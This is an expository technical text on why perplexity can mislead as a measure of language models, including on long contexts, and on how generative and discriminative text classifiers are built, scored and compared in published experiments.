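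Recalibration put the models back in the right order in the two-answer example, but *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that it does not do so for translation models trained with and without smoothing. Calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives its top choice and how often that choice is right, was 0.056 for the ordinary model and 0.019 for the smoothed one. Temperature scaling lowered the ordinary model's calibration error to 0.018 and slightly improved its Bleu score, but the smoothed model's score was still higher. The ordinary model had the lower log-perplexity at every temperature.

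The two-answer formula cannot produce this result, because in that formula accuracy and confidence in the top choice completely determine the loss. With 37,000 possible tokens, the loss also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. Smoothing trains a model to treat all wrong tokens alike, and Müller and colleagues showed in image classifiers that it erases information about which wrong answers resemble the right one. The same effect in translation would raise the loss whenever the correct next token was the model's second or third choice. This may be why perplexity stayed worse, though Müller and colleagues did not test that explanation.

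### Averaging over long texts

Suppose that a document of 1,000 tokens contains five tokens that answer a user's question. One change to the model gains 1 nat on each of the five, making each 2.7 times as probable. The average loss falls by 5/1,000, or 0.005. Another change does nothing for those five tokens but gains 0.01 nats on each of the other 995, making them about 1 per cent more probable. The average loss falls by 9.95/1,000, or 0.00995, nearly twice as much. A developer who went by perplexity would choose the second change, which the user would hardly notice. (Classifiers that model a text together with its label have a similar problem, because the label is such a small part of the total.)

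The dilution increases with document length. If the document had 100,000 tokens and still only five that mattered, reducing the loss on each of those five by 1 nat would lower the average loss by 0.00005 nats.

Researchers used to cite low perplexity as evidence that a model could process very long texts, since there were no comprehensive benchmarks for inputs as long as 100,000 tokens. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) tested this on three models with long context windows, using tasks such as question answering and summarisation. On most of the tasks, the models' results did not match their perplexity. LLaMA2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to that of the three models. Most words in a long report are predictable from the sentences just before them, so a model can ignore the rest of the report and still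 have low perplexity.

Perplexity can still track accuracy when the models are closely related. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites several studies that found no correlation between long-text perplexity and comprehension across different models. But when researchers extended the context of a single model, LLaMA2-7B, by various methods, the resulting versions' perplexity on government reports did correlate with their results on long-context tasks. These versions probably predict ordinary words about equally well, so more of the difference in perplexity comes from how they use distant text.

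### A failed copy with almost perfect perplexity

Veličković and colleagues proved that averaging can hide a failure almost completely. In their example, a model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and has to copy the string. The proof applies to Transformers whose way of representing token positions satisfies a condition called compactness, as most common methods do. It assumes that the model always writes the more probable bit and that its probabilities never fall below some fixed minimum. It also assumes that there is an endless string whose first N bits the model copies correctly and with high confidence, for every N.

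Take the first N bits of that string and flip one of them. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues (2025) implies that the model gives nearly the same probabilities for two inputs of the same length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. One flipped bit changes only 1/N of the positions, which is small enough once the string is long. The model therefore responds to the altered string by writing the original one, and gets the flipped bit wrong.

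The mistake barely raises the log-perplexity of the altered string. The other N − 1 bits have almost the same loss as before. The wrong bit has a larger loss, but the minimum probability limits it, and averaging divides it by N. If the model gave the correct bit a probability of 0.001, the loss would be 6.9 nats. This adds 0.0069 to the log-perplexity of a 1,000-bit string and 0.00007 to that of a 100,000-bit string. If the model is certain of every bit of the original string, the log-perplexity of the failed copies tends to zero as the strings grow.

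Making the model less confident would not solve the problem, because the model must be nearly certain of each bit to produce a long output exactly. A model that gives each correct bit a probability of 0.99 and samples its output would copy 1,000 bits without error about once in 23,000 attempts. With a probability of 0.9999, it would succeed about nine times in ten.

Experiments showed the same pattern. The researchers had a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google, copy strings of zeros and the same strings with the last bit changed to 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the zeros mostly stayed high and the probability of copying the altered string collapsed, while the log-perplexities of the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early.

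Accuracy per bit would miss this failure too, because only one bit is wrong and the share of correct bits also approaches 100 per cent as the string gets longer. Only a score that requires the whole string to match would show the error. The proof therefore counts more against averaging than against the logarithm in perplexity, as the researchers acknowledge. The wrong bit also contributes only 1/N of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the model during training, so training does very little to correct the mistake.

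### Scoring only the key tokens

If averaging is the problem, one remedy is to average over fewer tokens. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes LongPPL, a score that uses only "key tokens", those that depend on distant text. To find them, a separate evaluator model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from a nearby stretch of 4,096 tokens. A token is key if using all the preceding text raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats, making it more than about 7.4 times as probable, and gives it a probability above 0.135. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with all the preceding text. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

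Key tokens are rare. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied the same thresholds to 10,000 government reports of up to 32,768 tokens each and found that only 1.42 per cent of the tokens qualified. At that rate, an improvement of 1 nat on every key token lowers ordinary log-perplexity by about 0.014. An improvement of 0.0144 nats on every other token would lower it by the same amount.

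Fang and his co-authors computed both scores for a range of models on 50 government reports and correlated them with the models' results on three long-context benchmarks. The ideal correlation is again −1.

| Score | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LongPPL with graded weights instead of a cut-off | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

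Llama-3.1-8B, used as the evaluator, gave almost the same correlations as the much larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Three other threshold settings gave correlations between −0.75 and −0.96. But when each model was its own evaluator, LongPPL could no longer tell strong long-context models from weak ones.

Fang and colleagues also changed the training loss to give more weight to tokens that benefit from distant text. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on books, Llama-2-7B scored 46 per cent on LongEval with the new loss and 24 per cent with the ordinary loss. The gain on LongBench was only 1.3 points, and some other combinations of model, training data and benchmark gained less than 1 point. Still, the models differed only in how training weighted the tokens, so the result is stronger evidence that these tokens matter than a correlation would be.

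Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) provide an independent test in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data with the same tokenizer, varying only design details such as how the model compares distant tokens. After further training on long texts, the models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 on the long-context benchmark HELMET. Pretraining loss explained 29 per cent of the variation in these scores. Perplexity on 11 collections of held-out text, measured before the long-text training, explained at most 39 per cent, and very little for academic texts and code. The scores they publish for each model give a correlation of −0.81 between LongPPL and HELMET, so LongPPL explains 65 per cent of the variation. That is weaker than Fang's figures but much better than ordinary perplexity. The comparison somewhat favours LongPPL, because they measured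 it on the finished models and ordinary perplexity before the long-text training.

LongPPL corrects dilution only when a text has enough key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that texts with fewer than ten key tokens often give unstable values, sometimes extremely large ones, and excludes those texts. On short texts, ordinary perplexity may be better. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared several ways of writing out reasoning steps, all in short contexts. With Gemma-3 4B, ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how well each way worked, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL.

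Choosing which tokens to score is simpler when the right answers are known. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) measured perplexity only on the words of verified answers, given the question. Across four models, it tended to be lowest when the model recalled the full answer, higher when it recalled part of it, and highest when it failed. But someone has to supply the verified answers, so this score loses one of perplexity's main advantages, which is that it needs no labels.

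Neither method separates confidence from correctness. Both still average the logarithm of a probability, so a model that gets the key tokens right with low confidence can score worse than one that makes more mistakes. Fang and his co-authors attribute perplexity's poor record on long texts to the choice of tokens. Veličković and his co-authors accept that explanation but argue that the logarithmic score is a second cause.

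### Controlling for input length

A model's perplexity depends on how much context it gets, as the GPT-2 figures showed earlier. In *Rethinking Perplexity*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored several models on web text at lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. When the models could use all the preceding text, perplexity fell steadily as the inputs grew. For Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 13.07 to 10.31, and the share of tokens predicted correctly rose from 46.2 to 50.6 per cent. When the researchers cut the same inputs into windows of 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity was 13.05 at every length.

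Comparing models on inputs of different lengths can therefore hide large differences between them. Qwen2.5-32B, with roughly ten times as many parameters, had a perplexity of 10.06 on inputs of 1,024 tokens, only slightly better than the small model's 10.31 on inputs of 8,192. At equal lengths, the large model did clearly better, with 8.05 against 10.31 on the longest inputs. Cheng and colleagues recommend testing models at several lengths and treating the length and the scoring method as part of the result.

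This makes comparisons of perplexity fairer, but at any fixed length, five answer tokens still carry the same small weight in the average, and the model's confidence still affects the score. Cheng and his co-authors did not test the models on tasks such as answering questions about a long document, so their experiments do not show whether perplexity predicts such results any better once length is fixed.

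## How a language model becomes a classifier, and how it is scored

A classifier is a program that gives each text a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A discriminative classifier learns to predict the label directly from the text. A generative classifier has a language model for each label and picks the label whose model gives the text the highest probability. It therefore has a perplexity as well as an accuracy, and improving one can worsen the other.

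### Bayes' rule and naive Bayes

For a text x and a label y, a generative classifier relies on Bayes' rule:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x)

P(y) is the prior, which is how common the label is before anyone reads the text. P(x | y) is the likelihood, the probability that the language model for label y gives the text. P(x) is the probability of the text whatever its label. It is the same for every label, so the classifier can ignore it and choose the label with the highest value of

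log P(x | y) + log P(y)

To build such a classifier, a developer sorts the training texts by label, trains a language model on each group and estimates the priors from the group sizes. The classifier then computes the log probability of a new text under each model, adds the log prior for that model's label and picks the label with the highest total.

The simplest version is naive Bayes, which ignores word order and treats the words of a text as independent once the label is known. Each label's model is then a unigram model, which gives a word the same probability in any context. In *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) demonstrate the method on five tiny reviews. The three negative reviews, such as "just plain boring", have 14 words in total, and the two positive ones, such as "the most fun film of the summer", have nine. Together, the five reviews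 contain 20 different words.

The new review is "predictable with no fun". The classifier skips "with" because the word does not occur in the training reviews. For the other words, Jurafsky and Martin add one to every count, because a word that never occurred under a label would otherwise have a probability of zero there and rule out that label regardless of the other words. "Predictable" occurs once in the negative reviews, so its probability there is (1 + 1) / (14 + 20), or 2/34.

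| | Negative | Positive | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 3/5 | 2/5 | +0.41 |
| "predictable" | 2/34 | 1/29 | +0.53 |
| "no" | 2/34 | 1/29 | +0.53 |
| "fun" | 1/34 | 2/29 | −0.85 |
| Total | 0.000061 | 0.000033 | +0.62 |

The classifier correctly chooses "negative", giving it a probability of 0.65. The last column shows how much each word contributes. "Fun" counts as evidence for a positive review, even though it comes after "no", because naive Bayes ignores order.

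### N-gram and neural versions

A model that uses preceding words can learn that "fun" after "no" is typical of bad reviews. Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, built classifiers from unigram models, from models that predict each word from the previous two, and from LSTMs, which are neural networks that read a text word by word and keep a running summary of what they have read.

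The LSTM classifier has two versions. One has a separate LSTM for each label, so a developer can add a label by training one more model, but the classifier grows with every label. The other has a single LSTM for all labels. It learns a list of 100 numbers for each label and combines that list with its running summary whenever it predicts a word. Both versions use the label frequencies in the training data as priors. Ding and Gimpel (2019), in *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification*, add a hidden variable with 10 or 30 possible values to the single-LSTM version, to capture differences between texts with the same label. Their classifier sums the probability of the text over all the values.

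More recent classifiers use Transformers. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) counts several kinds of language model as generative, including models that predict the next token, models that fill in masked words, and diffusion models, which recover a text from a corrupted version in several steps. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) distinguishes fully generative classifiers, which compare the likelihood of the text under every label, from pseudo-generative ones, which train with a language-modelling objective but predict the label as a token. A pseudo-generative classifier processes the text only once, while a fully generative one scores it once per label, or 14 times for a task with 14 categories.

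A discriminative classifier usually has an encoder, a network that turns the text into a list of numbers, and a final layer that turns this list into a probability for each label. Training minimises −log P(y | x), the loss on the correct label. The classifier doesn't give the text itself a probability, so it has no perplexity on the text. Researchers can measure accuracy for both generative and discriminative classifiers, which is one reason they use it to compare them. Yogatama's and Ding's teams trained their generative classifiers to give texts and labels a high joint probability, but used accuracy on held-out examples to decide when to stop training.

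### The better predictor as the worse classifier

Suppose a positive review has 20 tokens, and positive and negative reviews are equally common. Two developers have each trained one language model for positive reviews and another for negative ones.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the positive model | −40.2 | −36.5 |
| Log-probability under the negative model | −42.0 | −36.1 |
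| Perplexity under the positive model | 7.46 | 6.20 |
| Perplexity under the negative model | 8.17 | 6.08 |
| Probability that the review is positive | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Chosen label | Positive | Negative |

Pair B predicts the review better but assigns it the wrong label. Its positive model gives the review a probability about 40 times higher than pair A's does, but the label depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models in a pair give the review. This difference is 1.8 nats in favour of the right label for pair A and 0.4 nats in favour of the wrong label for pair B.

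When the priors are equal, the classifier chooses the label whose model has the lower perplexity on the text. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) uses the same rule, choosing the class with the lowest generation loss. Perplexity therefore determines which label a pair of models chooses, but comparing perplexity between pairs does not show which pair classifies better.

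The reason is that the joint probability of a text and its label splits into two parts:

log P(x, y) = log P(y | x) + log P(x)

Generative training maximises the sum, but only log P(y | x) matters for classification. In the example, the parts are:

| | Label given the text | Text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | −0.15 | −40.74 | −40.89 |
| Pair B | −0.91 | −36.28 | −37.19 |

Pair B is 0.76 nats worse on the label and 4.46 nats better on the text, so it has the better total.

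As the text gets longer, its loss increasingly outweighs the loss on the label. With two equally common labels, guessing gives a loss of 0.69 nats per review, so perfect labelling could reduce the loss by at most that much. A 500-token review at 2 nats per token has a loss of 1,000 nats on the text. Predicting every token 0.01 nats better would reduce this by 5 nats, more than seven times as much as perfect labelling. If that improvement were the same under both labels, no predicted label would change.

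### Evidence that the text part dominates

Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997), in *Bayesian Network Classifiers*, pointed out this split and tested its consequences on records rather than texts. Each record had a class and a set of attributes, such as a patient's age and glucose level. The classifiers were Bayesian networks, which describe which attributes depend on which others and with what probabilities. Friedman and colleagues searched for the network that gave the records the highest joint probability, with a penalty for each additional parameter.

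On 25 data sets, the resulting networks were significantly more accurate than naive Bayes on six and significantly less accurate on another six. All the data sets on which they did poorly had more than 15 attributes. This is expected, because the part of the score that measures how well a network models the attributes grows with their number, while the part for the class stays about the same size. On two data sets where the networks did much worse, with 35 and 36 attributes, the chosen networks used only five attributes to predict the class. The search discarded useful attributes because they did not improve the overall score enough to offset the penalty.

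One remedy is to maximise only the sum of log P(y | x), which Friedman and his colleagues called the conditional log likelihood. This was hard to do in 1997. The parameters that maximise the joint probability can be computed directly from counts, but finding those that maximise the conditional log likelihood takes a gradual numerical search, which the researchers would have had to repeat for every candidate network. They instead kept maximising the joint probability, but used networks in which every attribute depended on the class, as in naive Bayes, and could depend on at most one other attribute. These networks were more accurate than naive Bayes overall. Discriminative neural classifiers now minimise the label loss with the same kind of gradual search that trains all neural networks, so the obstacle has largely gone.

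Azeraf, Monfrini and Pieczynski (2022), in *Deriving discriminative classifiers from generative models*, argue that the word "generative" describes how people build a classifier and not how it decides, because the best decision depends only on P(y | x). They show this by rewriting naive Bayes. For a text of n words, Bayes' rule turns each P(w | y) into P(y | w) × P(w) / P(y). The factors P(w) are the same for every label, so they drop out, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest value of

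P(y)¹⁻ⁿ × P(y | w₁) × P(y | w₂) × … × P(y | wₙ)

This formula uses the probability of a label given a word but not the probability of any text, so a developer can keep the assumptions of naive Bayes without modelling how people write.

### Poor probabilities and correct labels

Conversely, a poor model of the text can be a good classifier. Naive Bayes predicts text badly because it ignores context. It also counts related evidence more than once. If "edge" nearly always comes with "of your seat" in positive reviews, naive Bayes treats the four words as four separate signs of a positive review.

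*On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) explains why this often does little harm. Suppose the true probability of the positive class is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates it as 0.99. The estimate is very bad, but "positive" is still the best choice, and accuracy depends only on the choice.

They also worked out how often double counting changes the decision in a simple case. A record has three attributes, and two of them are copies of each other. Let p be the probability of the positive class given the copied attribute, and q its probability given the remaining one, with the classes equally common. The best classifier chooses "positive" when q is above 1 − p. Naive Bayes counts the copied attribute twice and chooses "positive" when q is above

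(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If p is 0.6, the thresholds are 0.40 and 0.31, so naive Bayes chooses the wrong label only when q lies between them. When q is 0.8, it gives the positive class a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.86, but it still chooses the right label.

Domingos and Pazzani also proved that, for two classes, naive Bayes makes the best choice in half of the space of possible probabilities. Random guessing would do as well on that measure, so their experiments are stronger evidence. On 28 data sets, naive Bayes had an average accuracy of 79.1 per cent, compared with 76.2 to 77.6 per cent for three more sophisticated methods. The degree of dependence between attributes explained at most 4 per cent of the variation in its lead over each method. This shows that good classification does not require good probabilities. Because the data sets were mostly small sets of records, the experiments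 do not show how naive Bayes compares with modern text classifiers.

### Classifying from a prompt

A large pretrained model can classify texts without separate training for each label. The developer writes a phrase for each label and compares the phrases' probabilities, as with the options of a multiple-choice question. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) uses the review "A three-hour cinema master class" as an example. The model calculates how probable "It was great" and "It was terrible" are as the next words, and the more probable phrase determines the label. The probability of the review itself does not affect the decision.

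The developer can also put a few labelled examples in front of the review. Min and her co-authors gave the model one example at a time and multiplied the resulting probabilities. This needs less memory than putting all the examples in one prompt, and the order of the examples no longer matters.

#### Competition between wordings

The probability of a label phrase depends on its wording as well as its meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", a rare phrase, so "puddle" may score highest of the four even though the model's probabilities favour some kind of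 bath.

Their remedy is to divide by how probable the option would be without the question:

score = P(option | question) / P(option | a short neutral phrase)

The neutral phrase can be as simple as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.003 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral phrase, while "puddle" has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but "whirlpool bath" scores higher because it is 300 times more probable after the question than after the neutral phrase, compared with 10 times for "puddle".

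Holtzman and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. On HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6 to 53.5 per cent.

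Higher accuracy does not prove that competition between wordings was the problem. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) calculates an upper limit on the effect of this competition by adding up the probabilities of the listed options. The remainder is the most that other wordings could have taken. If it is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options, competition cannot have changed the answer. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 would raise "puddle" to at most 0.45, which is still below 0.55.

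Listing the options in the prompt and adding an example or two greatly reduces the leftover probability. With models trained to follow instructions and two examples in the prompt, competition could have affected at most 5 per cent of the answers on each of three question sets. Accuracy did not always improve, and it fell substantially for OPT-30B and GPT-3 Curie, which were trained only to predict the next token. Dividing by the neutral probability helped when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered accuracy for the models that benefited from seeing them, so the best way to score labels depends on the model.

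#### Noisy-channel scoring

Min and her co-authors instead use the probability of the review given the label. The model calculates how likely "A three-hour cinema master class" is to follow "It was great", and how likely it is to follow "It was terrible". They call this a channel model, after the noisy-channel approach to translation, which has the same form as the formula that IBM's speech group used for words and sounds. This method makes a single pretrained model a generative classifier, which, with a uniform prior, chooses the label that gives the review the lowest perplexity.

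The noisy-channel classifier scores the same review under every label, so how common each label phrase is matters less. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) / P(y) equals P(x | y) / P(x), so Holtzman's score and the noisy-channel score should rank the labels in the same way. But a language model computes Holtzman's score with the review first and the noisy-channel score with the label first, so the two rankings can differ. Min and colleagues tested both with GPT-2 on 11 classification tasks, and the best noisy-channel method beat the best direct one by 3.1 points in average accuracy.

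Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that in noisy-channel scoring, an answer that suits many questions spreads its probability over all of them, which makes any one question less probable. "Water" could therefore lose to a rarer answer. The prior P(y) would correct this bias if "water" were the right answer more often, but Min and her co-authors assume that all labels are equally common.

### Class imbalance, F1 and the cost of errors

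Accuracy is the natural score when the labels are about equally common, all mistakes are equally bad and only the chosen label matters. When one label is much more common than the others, a high accuracy can mean little. In one of Domingos and Pazzani's data sets, on thyroid disease, always guessing the most common class gives 95.3 per cent, only 2.2 points below naive Bayes's 97.5 per cent. In another, on patients recovering from surgery, the same strategy gives 71.2 per cent, and all the methods they tested did worse.

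A common alternative is F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that the classifier was right to flag, with recall, the share of the items it should have flagged that it did flag:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One classifier flags no one. Another flags 80 patients, 40 of whom have the disease, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.8.

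| | Flags nobody | Flags 80 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Cost if a missed case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm | 500 | 140 |
| Cost if a false alarm is 10 times as bad as a missed case | 50 | 410 |

F1 shows a difference that accuracy does not, so it is the better score when the rare label matters most. With several labels, researchers often average the F1 scores of all the labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. But F1 gives a missed case the same weight as a false alarm. If the last row described a spam filter whose user hates losing genuine messages, the classifier with the better F1 could be the worse choice. When some mistakes are worse than others, as in medical diagnosis, Domingos and Pazzani recommend using a table of how serious each type of mistake is.

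### Label loss and unstable predictions

As in the earlier spam example, accurate probabilities can serve users with different costs. The best decision is to flag an item when its probability is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

The threshold is 0.09 when a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.91 when a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed case. The label loss, the average of −log P(y | x) over the test items, measures how good these probabilities are. It is the log-perplexity of the labels alone, without the text part of the joint probability, so long texts cannot dominate it. On the 20-token review, pair A's label loss is 0.15 nats and pair B's is 0.91, worse than the 0.69 from giving each label probability 0.5. The label loss therefore ranks the pairs correctly, unlike perplexity on the text.

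Like any log-perplexity, the label loss penalises poor calibration. In Domingos and Pazzani's example, the positive class has a true probability of 0.51. A classifier that gives it 0.99 has an expected label loss of 2.26 nats, compared with 0.69 for one that gives the true probability, although both choose the same label. The label loss is therefore a good score when a program ranks items by probability or sends uncertain ones to a person, but it can mislead when only the chosen label matters.

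All of these are averages over a test set, so they can stay the same while individual predictions change. Accuracy, for example, does not change if five right answers become wrong and five wrong ones become right. To test how often the computing set-up alone changes predictions, Kasa and colleagues trained 180 classifiers and ran each on the same texts under different set-ups. Changing how many texts a classifier processed at once never changed a label at full numerical precision, but at reduced precision it shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between labels.

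Padding, the filler that makes texts the same length so that a computer can process them together, had a larger effect on labels. Changing the amount of padding altered about one in five predictions by the classifiers built on GPT-2 but none by the classifiers built on BERT, an encoder. In the GPT-2 classifiers, the padding came before the text, which moved every word to a later position and so changed the model's input. Numbering the positions from the first real word removed the effect. Accuracy and F1 do not show which predictions have changed, so a developer has to compare the labels text by text to find such a fault.

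## Experiments comparing generative and discriminative text classifiers

When labelled examples are plentiful, discriminative classifiers are usually more accurate than generative ones, as we might expect, since their training doesn't include predicting the text. When examples are scarce, generative classifiers are often more accurate, and they also make it easier to add a label later. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained from scratch, so it may not apply to the large pretrained models in use today.

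### Learning speed and final error

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared naive Bayes with its discriminative counterpart, logistic regression. Both methods give each feature of an input, such as a word, a weight for or against a label, then choose a label based on the sum of the weights. Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately, using counts, as in the film review example. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to fit the correct labels.

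With unlimited training data, logistic regression finds the best weights that any classifier of this form could have, so naive Bayes can match its error rate but not beat it. In the earlier "edge of your seat" example, logistic regression can divide the evidence among the four words instead of counting it four times. Ng and Jordan prove the result for a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of wrong labels on the training data. They treat the usual version, which minimises the label loss, as an approximation to it.

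Naive Bayes can reach its own, higher final error with far less data, because it only has to estimate how common each feature is under each label. If there are m examples of a label, the chance that one such estimate is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02m). Two labels and n features require 2n estimates, so the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most

4n × e^(−0.02m)

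Keeping this below 5 per cent takes about 450 training examples for 100 features and about 680 for 10,000. A hundred times as many features need only about 50 per cent more data, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For logistic regression, it can grow in proportion to the number of features.

Thousands of small errors in the estimates could still add up to a wrong label. Ng and Jordan show that this is unlikely if a fixed share of the features carries information about the label and the features do not depend too strongly on one another. The evidence for the right label then grows with the number of features, as the combined errors do.

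"On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers" tested its theory on 15 data sets, including medical and voting records, and averaged each result over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. Naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the number grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on data sets too small to show what would happen with more data.

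### Recurrent networks

The theory covers only linear classifiers, which add up weights in this way. Yogatama and colleagues looked for the same pattern in LSTMs, using six collections of news articles, reviews, encyclopedia entries and questions, with between 115,000 and 1,395,000 training texts each. These are the accuracies in per cent after training on all the texts:

| Classifier | AG News | Sogou | Yelp, 2 labels | Yelp, 5 labels | DBpedia | Yahoo |
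|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 90.0 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 51.4 | 96.0 | 68.7 |
| Generative, one LSTM per label | 90.7 | 93.5 | 90.0 | 51.9 | 94.8 | 70.5 |
| Generative, one shared LSTM | 90.6 | 90.3 | 88.2 | 52.7 | 95.4 | 69.3 |
| Discriminative LSTM | 92.1 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 59.6 | 98.7 | 73.7 |

The discriminative LSTM did best on all six datasets, outscoring the better of the two generative LSTMs by 1.4 to 6.9 points. On DBpedia, naive Bayes beat both generative LSTMs even though it ignores word order.

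Yogatama's team then trained on only 5, 20, 100 or 1,000 texts per label. The shared generative LSTM beat the discriminative one in almost all these cases, except on AG News. Even for these small training sets, they used 5,000 more labelled texts from each collection to decide when to stop training. Someone with only 20 labelled texts could not do this, so the accuracies for the smallest training sets are probably optimistic for both kinds of classifier.

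Ding and Gimpel repeated the comparison and added their hidden-variable classifier. Their accuracies on AG News, which has four labels, were:

| Texts per label | Discriminative | Generative | Generative with hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.2 | 35.1 | 47.4 |
| 20 | 43.7 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| 1,000 | 78.1 | 84.0 | 86.1 |
| All | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.1 |

The ordinary generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one on the smallest training sets and better with 100 or 1,000 texts per label. The hidden variable helped most when training data were scarce. To test whether this advantage came from extra parameters, Ding and Gimpel gave the ordinary generative classifier the same number of parameters, but its accuracy did not improve.

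On DBpedia, the hidden-variable classifier led the discriminative one by 41.8 points with 20 texts per label. They were level with 1,000, and the hidden-variable classifier was 2.4 points behind with all the data. Across the six collections, the discriminative classifier tended to be best once there were about 5,000 to 10,000 texts per label. Ding and Gimpel cut every text to 80 tokens to save memory, which lowered all the accuracies, but they found similar trends at other lengths.

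### Transformers of different sizes

For *Generative or Discriminative?*, a team at Amazon compared five kinds of Transformer classifier:

- The encoder is the discriminative classifier.
- The label-first model is fully generative, and predicts the text after reading the label.
- The label-last model has the same design but reads the text first and predicts the label as the final token.
- The masked-word model learns to fill in hidden words, and classifies a text by filling in the last word of "The label is …".
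- The diffusion model learns to repair damaged text, and recovers the label in the same way.

The team trained each kind with 1, 6 and 12 layers on nine collections of reviews, news, tweets and other short texts. They used training sets of 128 to 4,096 examples as well as the full data, which ranged from about 7,000 to 120,000 texts per collection. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 training runs. They measured performance with weighted F1, which is the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

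| Size | Best with few examples | Best with all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | None (all were close to guessing) | Encoder |
| 6 layers | Diffusion | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 layers | Label-first and diffusion ahead of the encoder | Masked-word |

Ng and Jordan's pattern therefore appeared with 6 layers but not with 1, where only the encoder kept improving as the data grew. With 12 layers, the generative classifiers led when data were scarce, but their lead over the encoder shrank with more examples, and the masked-word model did best. With few examples, the label-first model generally beat the label-last model, whose results varied more between repeats, but the label-last model was better with many examples.

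The models received very different amounts of training. The encoder went through its training data 30 times and the masked-word model 200 times, while the diffusion model had 200,000 updates. If these settings were the same for every training-set size, an encoder with 128 examples in batches of 32 had only 120 updates. Some of the generative lead on small training sets may therefore come from longer training. The earlier LSTM results also favor generative models on small training sets, and they avoid this problem because the researchers stopped training each model when its accuracy on held-out texts was best.

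The Amazon team suggests that the masked-word model did so well with 12 layers because filling in words works like pretraining, a benefit that a large encoder trained only on labels misses. If so, the masked-word model's lead may disappear in practice, since most developers start from a pretrained encoder. The team trained everything from scratch so that pretraining data would not affect the comparison, and left pretrained models to later work. Their largest models had between 110 and 160 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models.

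### Adding labels later

A business may need a new category after its classifier is already in use. Yogatama and colleagues simulated this by giving their LSTMs one label at a time, without letting them return to texts with earlier labels. The final accuracies were:

| Data set | Labels | Generative, one LSTM per label | Generative, shared LSTM | Discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 40.5 |
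| Yelp | 5 | 52.7 | 51.4 | 20.0 |
| Yahoo | 10 | 70.5 | 68.5 | 10.0 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 94.8 | 95.7 | 8.3 |

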